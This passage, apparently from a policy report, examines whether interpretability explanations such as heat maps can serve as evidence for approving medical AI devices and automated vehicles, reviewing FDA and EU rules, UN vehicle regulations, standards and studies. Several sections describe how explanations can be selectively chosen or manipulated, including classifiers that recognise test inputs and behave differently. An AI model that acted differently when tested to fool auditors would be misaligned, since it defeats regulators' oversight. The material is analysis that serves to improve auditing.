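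A developer searching for an equally accurate model with a different explanation has more alternatives when the inputs share information. A model can use either of two inputs that carry the same information, whereas shifting importance between inputs reduces accuracy if they are all independent. X-ray images probably allow many such alternatives, because neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information.

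This kind of search is not always a problem for a safety case. An analyst who claims that height protects against heart disease while omitting the models that show the opposite misleads people about medicine. But if a company trains several X-ray classifiers and submits one that really ignores chest drains, patients benefit. The risk is that the search instead finds a classifier whose heat map wrongly shows that it ignores them.

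Suppose the company trains five classifiers and submits one with a reassuring map. Under the weaker error rates used earlier, a map looks reassuring for 70% of flawed models and 95% of sound ones. If each classifier independently has a 10% chance of relying on the drain, the submitted one has a 7.6% chance of relying on it, the same as if the company had trained only one. But classifiers trained on the same films are likely to share their shortcuts. If either all five rely on the drain or none do, and the maps' errors are independent, the chance remains about 10%, as it did when the company tried five methods on one model. The regulator therefore needs to know how many models the company trained, as well as how many analyses it ran.

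Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer with the raw data could train many plausible models and check whether the reported explanation is typical of them. An explanation far from typical would suggest selection. They also recommend that analysts register their plans in advance, in enough detail to cover the range of models they might try. They present no evidence that anyone outside their experiments has searched among models for a preferred explanation, and studies of real sponsors would be needed to show how often results favor them. An analyst could also select in good faith, by adjusting a model until its explanation looks sensible.

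### Bordt and colleagues' argument from opposed interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations produced after a decision are unsuitable when the provider and the recipient want different things. They accept that such explanations help developers find faults, because everyone involved wants a better model. But a bank explaining a rejected loan has an incentive to make the decision hard to challenge.

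They argue that the bank has a great deal of freedom because a complex model has no single true reason for a decision. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and, within limits, the model itself. In one of their examples, two diabetes models agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. On German loan data, they found more than 100 different changes per applicant that would have reversed the decision. Fewer than half of the changes that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision.

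An outsider can check whether an explanation matches the model only by querying the model. Bordt and colleagues say that an examiner who can query it should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. They conclude that explanations of individual decisions are either trivial or harmful when the developer and the examiner have opposing interests.

### How the argument fares when the regulator has full access

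The assumption of opposed interests is only partly true of product approval. Bordt and colleagues describe medical diagnosis as partly cooperative, since the company and the doctors both want a useful tool. A company seeking approval also has reasons to avoid selling a dangerous product. But it wants the approval, so its interests may differ from the regulator's when an analysis gives a doubtful result shortly before the filing date.

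Full access does not produce a single true answer to a broad question such as why the classifier flagged a film. But narrower questions can have definite answers. If the regulator specifies exactly how to edit the drain out of a film, anyone who makes that edit and reruns the model will find the same change in the score.

The company has much less freedom to choose the explanation if the regulator sets the method, its settings and the reference data, or runs the analysis itself. But the company still chose the model, and Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner would struggle to show that a reasonable-looking design was inappropriate. They think code review could expose some explicit manipulation. It would be less useful against tampering like that of Heo and colleagues, which changes only the network's weights. The regulator could retrain the network from the company's data and compare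 the two networks' maps, but perhaps few regulators have the staff and computers to do this routinely.

The advice to ignore explanations and test the model directly has some theoretical support. Bhattacharjee (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, considered auditors who can see only a model's decisions and the explanations supplied with them. Checking that the explanations are consistent with the decisions can take a very large number of queries, especially when the model has many inputs. Without such a check, users cannot rule out that the explanations are completely made up.

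In the *XAudit* (2022) experiments, explanations substantially reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, although the worst cases remained difficult. The paper leaves audits with incorrect explanations to later research, so this benefit may not extend to explanations that a company has manipulated.

Explanations can also help researchers choose what to test, as heat maps did for DeGrave and colleagues. But a regulator may skip a test if a heat map wrongly indicates that the model ignores the chest drain. Bordt and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest against reassuring explanations that a company offers in place of tests.

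Direct tests can also be manipulated. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies how someone could alter the data given to an auditor to make a model appear to meet a fairness standard, and how to detect this statistically. A regulator therefore needs some data that did not come from the company. Even then, a classifier built like those of Slack and colleagues might recognise digitally edited films and behave differently on them. Real films of the same patients before and after doctors inserted a drain would be harder to recognise as a test, but the lungs would also have changed between films.

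## What medical device regulators ask for and what manufacturers file

By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 medical devices that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The first dates from 1995, and most are for radiology, cardiology or neurology. FDA asks manufacturers for extensive evidence of how well a device performs but very little about how its model reaches an output.

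### How a device reaches the American market

A device's route to market depends mainly on its risk. A company with a moderate-risk device usually files a 510(k) notification and must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The predicate need not use AI. If a low- or moderate-risk device has no suitable predicate, the company can request a De Novo classification, which creates a new device type. High-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires clinical evidence. Most AI devices have used the 510(k) route.

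A 510(k) for the collapsed-lung classifier would therefore compare it with an earlier product. If both products relied on chest drains to identify collapsed lungs, and both companies tested on patients who already had drains, the comparison would not reveal the fault.

The federal regulation for software that reorders a radiologist's reading queue (21 CFR 892.2080) describes a device that does not mark or highlight any location in the original image. The company could send FDA its heat maps as evidence, but a product of this type could not use them to direct a radiologist to part of the image.

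### What FDA counts as validation

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance from January 2025, gives the fullest account of what manufacturers should submit. FDA uses "validation" to mean objective evidence that a device can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use. AI developers often use the word for tuning a model during training, and FDA asks them not to use it that way in a filing.

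Much of the advice is meant to stop a company from selecting favorable results. The company should finish the study protocol and the statistical analysis plan before the validation study begins, even if the study uses existing records. The plan states the primary endpoints (the measures that decide whether the study succeeds) and the values they must reach, justifies the sample size, and explains how the company will correct for testing several hypotheses at once. Afterwards, the company should justify any repeated test or departure from the plan. It should also report which version of the model it tested, so that FDA can check that nobody adjusted the model after seeing the results.

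Developers should not see the test data, which should generally come from hospitals that supplied no training data. FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. In a study of a diagnostic device, the experts who establish the true diagnosis should not know the device's output, and the device's users should not know the true diagnosis. For products that help doctors interpret images, the main study typically compares how doctors perform with and without the device.

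The draft includes a fictional 510(k) summary as an example of what FDA has in mind. The product uses electrocardiograms to screen for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart wall. The company trained a neural network on 30,000 patients from two hospital networks and tested it on 25,000 from five health systems. To pass, the network needed lower 95% confidence limits of at least 75% for sensitivity and at least 50% for the share of its positive results that were correct. It passed, with a sensitivity of 84% (lower limit 82.9%) and 55.3% of its positive results correct (lower limit 54.1%). Among 1,000 patients, 200 of them with the disease, it would correctly flag 168 and wrongly flag 136.

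The summary also reports results by race, age, hospital and model of ECG machine, because good average performance can hide poor performance in one group. Some of these groups are too small to be informative. American Indian and Alaska Native patients make up 1.3% of the sample, or about 325 people. If the disease is equally common in every group, about 65 of these patients have it. The reported sensitivity of 81.6% would then have a confidence interval from roughly 72% to 91%, which extends below the 75% required of the whole study. FDA expects a company to recruit enough patients for a firm conclusion about a group only if the company makes a specific claim about that group.

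FDA also warns about software that rejects poor-quality images, because the rejected images may be the difficult ones. Suppose the X-ray company tests 1,000 films with collapsed lungs, and its software rejects 50 and flags 903 of the other 950. The company could report a sensitivity of 95%. FDA recommends a worst-case analysis that counts every rejected film as a failure, which would lower the figure to 90.3%.

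### Where explanations appear in the draft

The fictional summary contains no heat map or other explanation of how the network reaches its answers, and FDA's table of recommended documents does not list one. FDA mentions heat maps by name only once, as an example of a display that users might be able to switch on or off. Manufacturers should describe such settings and how they could affect users' decisions. The labelling should also explain any visualisation that adds context to an output.

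FDA gives more direct advice in an appendix. It accepts that explanation tools can make a model more transparent and increase a user's confidence in its output, but warns that they could "significantly mislead users" if the manufacturer has not designed them well and validated them for their intended users. It therefore says manufacturers should validate them through "appropriate testing". FDA does not specify the tests, but its concern with users suggests studies of whether doctors understand the display. It does not ask for weight randomisation, planted flaws or any other test of faithfulness. It also does not ask how many explanation methods a company tried, although it wants a justification for every repeated performance test.

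FDA warns about shortcuts, such as rulers in melanoma photographs or a single machine having recorded all the diseased cases. It notes that they are hard to find in complex models, especially when the test data contain the same misleading cue. It recommends better data, with independent test sites and separate results for different equipment and patients. For the X-ray classifier, the most useful subgroup would be patients with a collapsed lung and no drain. Drains are not on FDA's standard list of subgroups, but the list includes "other relevant confounding factors", so a company that suspected this shortcut could report those patients separately. The classifier's miss rate for them would be better evidence than a heat map because it measures the harm directly.

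An explanation can also go out of date. A manufacturer can file a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications and how it will assess them, and then make those changes without a new submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on such plans for AI devices. If a manufacturer retrains its network under such a plan, earlier heat maps do not establish what the new version relies on, so the manufacturer would have to repeat that analysis along with the performance tests.

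FDA had not finalised its January 2025 draft guidance by October 2026. The final version was on the second-tier list in FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. In April 2026 the head of FDA's device centre said that the agency was reviewing comments and still planned to finish it (MedTech Dive, 2026). It has since become a top priority for fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The final version may differ from the draft, and neither binds manufacturers, who can use other methods that satisfy the law.

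FDA's early thinking on language models also centres on performance. As of June 2026, it did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI. In August, FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on such devices for comment. The law firm Katten (2026) describes the paper's main proposal for review before sale as a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on the training of doctors. A device would first be tested on benchmarks, and the company would then confirm the device's performance in clinical use.

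### Software that escapes device regulation

Explanation has a much larger role in deciding whether FDA regulates a product at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from January 2026, clarifies how the agency interprets the exemption. The software must meet four conditions set by the Act:

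- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns such as ECG traces.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

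FDA does not review software that recommends antibiotics and displays the laboratory results and guideline behind each choice before it is sold, if it meets all four conditions that exclude software from the definition of a device. An X-ray classifier analyses images, so it remains a device no matter how well the company explains its outputs.

The antibiotic software may still give bad advice. Because it explains its recommendations, the law relies on the doctor to catch mistakes by checking the reasoning, rather than on a regulator to check the product. Citing the exemption therefore does not show that the software is safe, or even that its explanations are faithful to the model. In the 2025 draft, FDA says that a user can generally follow a simple decision tree, but that it may not be feasible to explain a deep neural network well enough for a user to completely understand the basis of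 its recommendations.

### European rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, also classifies devices by risk. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, or in class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A notified body must assess the manufacturer's evidence before a device in any of these classes goes on sale. National authorities designate these bodies, many of which are private companies, and manufacturers pay them. The manufacturer must provide a clinical evaluation and show that its software is reliable and performs as intended. The Regulation does not specifically require an explanation of how a model reaches its outputs.

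The EU's AI Act (2024) adds duties that come closer to explanation. A medical device that uses AI generally counts as high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", any features that help to explain an output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account but doesn't require any particular one.

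A heat map could help a manufacturer meet these duties, but a clear account of the device's error rates and the patients it is unsuitable for might work just as well. Article 15 sets separate requirements for accuracy and robustness, so good explanations cannot make up for poor performance. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them. That right applies to a separate list of uses, which includes emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general.

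As passed, the Act applied the high-risk duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as 2 August 2028. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would no longer apply to them directly.

### What manufacturers disclose

FDA publishes a summary for most devices it authorises, and researchers have used these summaries to study what manufacturers submit. In *The clinician-AI interface* (2024), McNamara, Yi and Lotter examined FDA-cleared products that help doctors interpret medical images. They recorded what each product displays and whether it offers any explanation of its predictions. Many products only triage images, the displays varied widely, and explanations were often limited.

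Public summaries of devices also provide few data or subgroup results. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) covered 130 devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. The summaries of 126 devices described only retrospective studies, which use data that already exist. Ninety-three devices had no public report of testing at more than one site, and only 17 summaries mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. Wu and colleagues also trained networks to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays from three American sites. The networks did substantially worse at sites that had not supplied their training data.

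*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) found similar gaps in a larger sample of 692 devices authorised up to 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the studies, and 81.6% did not give their ages. Fewer than half provided detailed performance results.

In the EU, only the highest-risk and implantable devices need a public summary of safety and clinical performance. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for public documents on 14 radiology products sold in Europe. They scored each product on how much of the expected information its documents contained, and the median score was 29%.

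These studies cannot show what regulators saw, because full filings are confidential and may contain much more than the public documents. FDA might have received subgroup results for many of the 113 devices whose summaries did not mention them. Outside researchers cannot check test results or heat maps that appear only in the confidential filings. In the 2025 draft, FDA recommends fuller public summaries that describe the training and test data, perhaps in a standard "model card". The suggested contents include accuracy, known biases and failure modes, but no explanation method.

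### The ventilator model as a safety argument

British health IT standards call for a safety case, and the ventilator study by Jia and colleagues shows how explanation could fit into one. They divide the development of a learned system into managing data, choosing an algorithm, training the model and checking it, followed by a decision on whether to deploy it. In their own project, they used explanation when choosing the training data and when checking the trained model.

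The safety argument itself relies on that check, in which the ranking of the model's inputs agreed with clinical knowledge. A ranking with ethnicity or gender near the top would have been a reason to investigate the model.

Jia and colleagues draw safety as a hexagon to explain why a sensible ranking is not enough. Its corners are performance, data management, the human–machine interface, robustness, explainability and other safety controls. Their example of another safety control is an online triage service in which certain words trigger an emergency response instead of more questions. A larger area means a safer system. They present the area as a rough guide, partly because most of the six factors are hard to measure. The area also depends on the order of the corners, so a regulator could not use it as a score.

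The hexagon still shows how much the ranking leaves open. A model can use sensible inputs and still recommend removing the breathing tube too early in one patient out of ten. A slightly wrong oxygen reading might reverse its advice, or a tired nurse might misread the screen. The FDA's draft covers these problems through performance studies, robustness and usability tests, and a risk management file. Explainability is the only one of the six corners without a substantial place in the recommended filing.

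### Whether approval should rest on performance

London (2019) defends this emphasis on performance in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Medicine has long used treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers discovered how it works, and researchers still do not fully understand how lithium works. Plausible theories have also led doctors to adopt treatments that later proved useless or harmful. London concludes that regulators should ask for evidence that a system is accurate and reliable at a particular task, and should confine its use to that task.

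Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion by examining the explanations themselves, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. A heat map for pneumonia may highlight an area that contains cloudy lung tissue and part of the heart's outline, without showing which of these the network used or whether it used them as a doctor would. Doctors tend to assume that the network used what they would have used. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that developers and auditors can learn from explanations. For decisions about individual patients, they recommend thorough validation inside and outside the hospitals that supplied the data, and they warn against requiring explainability for clinical use.

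Others object that accuracy is not all that matters to patients. In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020), Amann, Blasimme and colleagues argue that systems without explanations threaten core values of medical ethics, including patients' ability to make informed choices. This is a serious argument for giving patients explanations, but not evidence that systems that give explanations cause fewer injuries.

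*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case that raises a stronger objection, on grounds of safety. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the rule to send such patients home could have killed some of them. The most accurate model was a neural network, which scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression and 0.5 for guessing. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients, because they could not tell what else the network had learned.

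More testing on old records would not have exposed this fault, even with records from other hospitals that treated asthma the same way. London could reply that the researchers validated the model on the wrong task, since they tested predictions of death under existing care when the hospital needed to know who could safely go home. A trial of that decision would have shown the danger, but it might have harmed patients first. Reading the rules exposed the fault without that risk. The case supports Rudin's preference for readable models more than it supports heat maps, because the researchers found the fault by reading the model itself.

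The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because a tablet of aspirin is chemically the same in every hospital, while a classifier may receive different kinds of images at each site and may change when the company retrains it. London's position therefore requires validation at several sites and monitoring after sale. Ghassemi and colleagues also ask for external validation, but the public summaries seldom show that manufacturers have done it. When it is missing, an approver has more reason to want other evidence, but heat maps are a weak substitute because they performed poorly in tests with planted flaws.

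### A trial of explanations with a biased model

The American exemption for decision support and the EU's oversight duties both assume that clinicians can notice when software is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians do so. The study recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. Each participant received descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

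Participants judged two cases without AI and then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, strongly favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to see heat maps with the predictions. The biased models' heat maps highlighted parts of the film unrelated to the diagnosis, so an attentive reader had a chance to notice the problem.

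| What participants saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The biased predictions lowered participants' accuracy by far more than the standard predictions raised it. Heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the lost points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the study could not establish that they helped. Even if the true gain were 7.2 points, participants would have remained less accurate than they were without AI.

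The participants completed an online survey with no real patients and no colleagues to consult, and the study tested only one type of explanation. Training might help clinicians recognise a suspicious heat map, and a list of the inputs behind a prediction might be easier to judge than a coloured X-ray. A manufacturer that wants to claim a benefit from either could run the same kind of trial on its own product, including cases in which the model is wrong, and file the results.

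## What automotive standards ask for and what developers publish

Medical device makers must usually satisfy a regulator or notified body before selling a product. Makers of automated vehicles face a similar requirement in Europe, but in the United States they mostly certify their own products. Vehicle rules increasingly call for a safety case. Interpretability findings would fit naturally in one, but developers rarely have to include any.

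### Who must be convinced

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal motor vehicle safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles before sale, though it can investigate them and order recalls. No federal standard yet covers how well an automated driving system drives. NHTSA began work on one in March 2026, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The law requires such standards and their test procedures to be objective. A collision rate in staged scenarios would meet that requirement more easily than a heat map judged by eye.

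A company needs NHTSA's permission to sell a vehicle that does not meet an existing standard, for example because it has no brake pedal. One way to qualify for an exemption is to show that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply. NHTSA now adjusts the conditions of these exemptions as a driving system develops.

Otherwise the agency relies heavily on what happens after deployment. From June to December 2025 it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026, its follow-up on such reports had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls.

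The SELF DRIVE Act, proposed in Congress, would require manufacturers to write a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. A House panel advanced the bill in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the draft did not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported. A separate bill on heavy commercial vehicles, described in Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*, also includes a safety case but lets manufacturers certify their own compliance. NHTSA has withdrawn its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary evaluation and disclosure programme, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake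 Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

In Europe, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before manufacturers can sell it. For fully automated vehicles, the European Union sets performance requirements and tests, and also requires documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the driving system poses no unreasonable safety risk. The EU's AI Act adds little because it leaves vehicles to their type-approval law. Its transparency and human oversight duties, which could give a medical device maker a reason to provide explanations, do not apply directly to vehicles.

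Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for the government to authorise self-driving vehicles under safety principles that aim for them to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company can commit an offence by giving the authorities false safety information or withholding relevant information. American authorities penalised the robotaxi company Cruise for this kind of conduct after a crash in 2023. A company that submitted reassuring heat maps but withheld worrying ones might therefore take a legal risk under the Act. The full scheme still needs secondary legislation and guidance before it can operate, according to Shoosmiths' *UN Automated Driving Regulation*.

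### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules on automated driving. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they share most of their technical content but differ in legal force. UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, probably including EU members, Japan and South Korea, and those countries will recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for countries such as the United States, China and Canada. The United States voted for it, and according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is expected to start incorporating at least parts of such a regulation or explain in writing why it cannot.

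*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month, but Regulation No. 185 is taking longer. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to its parties on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object.

The rules cover systems that perform the whole driving task under specified conditions, including those that may ask a person to take over. A manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, credible test tools, a data recorder and a plan for monitoring vehicles in service. It must also submit a safety case, which the approval authority or a designated assessor reviews.

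According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the regulation relies more on these documents and on monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks. Assessors must therefore judge whether an argument is convincing, and the outcome depends heavily on what they look for.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes several of the relevant paragraphs. Foretellix sells test coverage software, so it has a commercial reason to stress coverage. The quoted paragraphs require a manufacturer to explain how it chose scenarios to give "reasonable coverage" of the system's operating conditions and their boundaries, and which metrics and targets it used. The scenarios must include normal driving, situations that call for prompt action to avoid a crash, and faults such as a failed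 sensor. Assessors then check whether the simulated, track and road tests together support the claims in the safety case.

These passages concern what the vehicle does across many situations rather than how a network reaches its decisions. A manufacturer could still use interpretability to meet them. If a heat map suggested that a pedestrian detector relied on shadows, for example, the manufacturer could add scenes under heavy cloud to its tests. The assessor would then consider the results of those tests, and the heat map would explain why the manufacturer had run them.

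Approval authorities may not be ready to assess more technical evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* records a proposal for a UN working group which warned that authorities and their technical services lacked a frame of reference for auditing the development of AI. Working papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) show that several questions remain open:

- Britain has found requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that match no requirement.
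- British officials have also considered separate approval for driving systems that a supplier sells to several car makers. This could avoid repeated assessments, but the supplier might withhold information from the car maker.
- The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system, under which authorities would examine how a company handles data, training and changes to its models. One aim is to avoid new approvals for every model update.
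- Japan has raised concerns about end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. It says their decisions are hard to see into and reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident.

In October 2026 Japan proposed that countries first identify the problems with end-to-end systems, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, before drafting any amendments. The group responsible has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals, which its mandate says must be performance-based and technology-neutral. A duty to explain one type of network would fit that mandate poorly, but requiring an account of why a vehicle crashed might fit better and would give manufacturers a practical reason to use interpretability.

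The European Commission has shown the same working group a different kind of evidence, drawn from recordings of human driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where guessing would score 0.5. An authority could monitor such a measure on any vehicle without access to its software.

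### What the technical standards say

Manufacturers also follow technical standards, which are usually not legally binding but influence what engineers and assessors expect. Four are especially relevant to learned components.

| Standard | Main subject | Place of interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | No specific role for learned models |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from a system that works as built but not well enough | One possible way to investigate a weakness |
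| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | One possible kind of evidence, at the developer's choice |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | One of several properties that may matter for safety |

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A pedestrian detector might fail to recognise a person in a wheelchair because its training images contained no wheelchairs. This would not be a malfunction, since the computer would have carried out the trained network's calculations correctly.

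ISO 21448 covers failures of this kind. It calls the limitation in the system a functional insufficiency and the circumstances that expose it a triggering condition. Developers must set a numerical acceptance criterion for each safety goal and targets that their tests must reach. An interpretability method might help them find triggering conditions, but they would still have to meet the targets.

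UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, requires a safety case and lists many topics the case should address, including training data and the robustness of learned components. It doesn't prescribe a design or test method. A developer can therefore cite an interpretability finding, but must argue that it is relevant, as with any other evidence.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the most specific of the four. It calls for an assurance argument for the AI system and treats explainability as one property among others, such as robustness. Developers decide which properties matter for their system and derive requirements from them. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue before experts have agreed on a full international standard. In 2023, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* found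 no industry consensus on which methods were sufficient to evaluate a learned function in a safety-critical setting.

None of the four standards requires a particular interpretability method. Companies benefit from this freedom because the best method for a camera network may be useless for a route planner, but they can also use it to choose the method with the most reassuring result.

### Burton's four categories of evidence

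Burton offers a more detailed account of what a safety case for a learned component should contain. It starts from a chain of causes. A limitation in the training data or the design leaves a weakness in the model, a certain input exposes the weakness, and the model makes an error. If nothing catches the error, the vehicle may do something unsafe. Burton sorts the evidence into four categories according to where it bears on this chain:

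1. Direct measurement estimates how often the whole system fails, usually from representative tests.
2. Evaluation of the model's weaknesses examines how errors are distributed, which conditions trigger them, how robust the model is to small changes in its input, and what its internals reveal.
3. Operation-time measures catch errors while the vehicle is driving. A radar, for example, may detect a person whom the camera network has missed.
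4. Design-time measures prevent weaknesses from arising, for example through better training data or a more suitable type of model.

Interpretability belongs mainly in the second category, among what Burton calls introspective measures. Burton warns that these may not directly measure the properties that lead to errors, but says they can complement other analyses or increase confidence in them. Burton's example is a heat map that helps engineers understand why a model failed on certain inputs, which is a debugging use that begins with a known failure.

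Interpretability has smaller roles elsewhere in the scheme. One operation-time measure could be to detect inputs unlike the training data by monitoring the network for unusual internal activity. Burton also lists "conceptual disentanglement", the degree to which a network represents concepts separately, as a possible metric for false alarms caused by misleading patterns in the training data. For example, a network might or might not represent a pedestrian separately from the crossing where pedestrians usually appear.

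For any such measure, the developer must also argue that the measured property is related to dangerous failures and that the method measures it accurately. The developer must then infer from the combined evidence that the system's failure rate is acceptable. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" and says the aim is to make it as small as possible.

The step from an interpretability finding to a safety claim is easier to judge when the finding is used in a measure that runs during operation, because a developer can express the measure's value as diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous errors that it catches. If a detector misses 4 pedestrians in every 1,000 and a monitor catches 3 of those 4, the coverage is 75% and one miss per 1,000 remains. Developers have no comparable figure for a heat map that merely looks sensible.

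### SMIRK, a published safety case

Few complete safety cases for learned vehicle components are public. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, along with the software. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a simulator. The team limited it to a rural road in clear daylight to keep the operating conditions simple.

SMIRK's radar first detects an object and estimates the time to a collision. If that time is less than four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, an autoencoder, checks whether the input resembles the training data by trying to reconstruct the image. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unfamiliar. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this network does not analyse the first network's internal activity. SMIRK brakes only if the first network detects a pedestrian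 and the second does not reject the input.

This second check matters because braking for no reason could cause a rear-end collision. SMIRK only assists a human driver, who should brake for a pedestrian anyway but may not be able to prevent a crash if the car suddenly stops by itself.

The central safety requirement is that SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team turned this into measurable requirements for the pedestrian detector:

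- It must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- It must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It must produce false alarms in no more than 0.1% of images.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, it must not miss a pedestrian within 80 metres more than once.
- It must place a pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position.

If misses were random, a detector could miss only about 3% of pedestrians in each image and still meet the fourth requirement. At a 7% miss rate, it would miss the same person at least twice in about 4% of five-image sequences, four times the permitted share. Real misses are correlated, because a pose or coat that causes a miss in one image will probably cause another in the next. Burton notes more generally that successive errors are harder to filter out than scattered ones.

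The argument follows guidance from the University of York that divides the work into stages, from defining the component's role to integrating it into the system. The team provides evidence for each stage, including records of how it generated the data and trained the network. It tested the detector on images not used in training, reported results separately for groups such as children, and then tested the whole system in the simulator.

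None of the requirements concerns how the network recognises a pedestrian, so the argument does not need an interpretability finding. This is reasonable because the team makes claims about error rates in simulation, which tests measure directly.

An interpretability method could become useful if the safety case were extended to real roads. All of the images came from one simulator, so the detector might rely on a quirk of that simulator, such as the sharp outline around each figure. As with the chest drain, more tests on the same kind of images would not reveal this shortcut. The autoencoder would not flag the outline either, because the images it was trained on also contain it. A heat map might lead the team to suspect the outline, but trials with real images would better test whether the detector works without it.

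### Concept analysis of pedestrian detectors

From 2019 to 2022, the German research project KI Absicherung brought car makers, suppliers and research institutes together to work out how to argue that a learned pedestrian detector is safe. Some of its researchers studied the networks' internal workings, which the SMIRK team did not do.

*Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021) reports that three standard networks mostly represented a body part in the same way whether the person appeared large or small in the image. To test this, Schwalbe trained classifiers similar to probes to locate body parts using only a network's internal activity.

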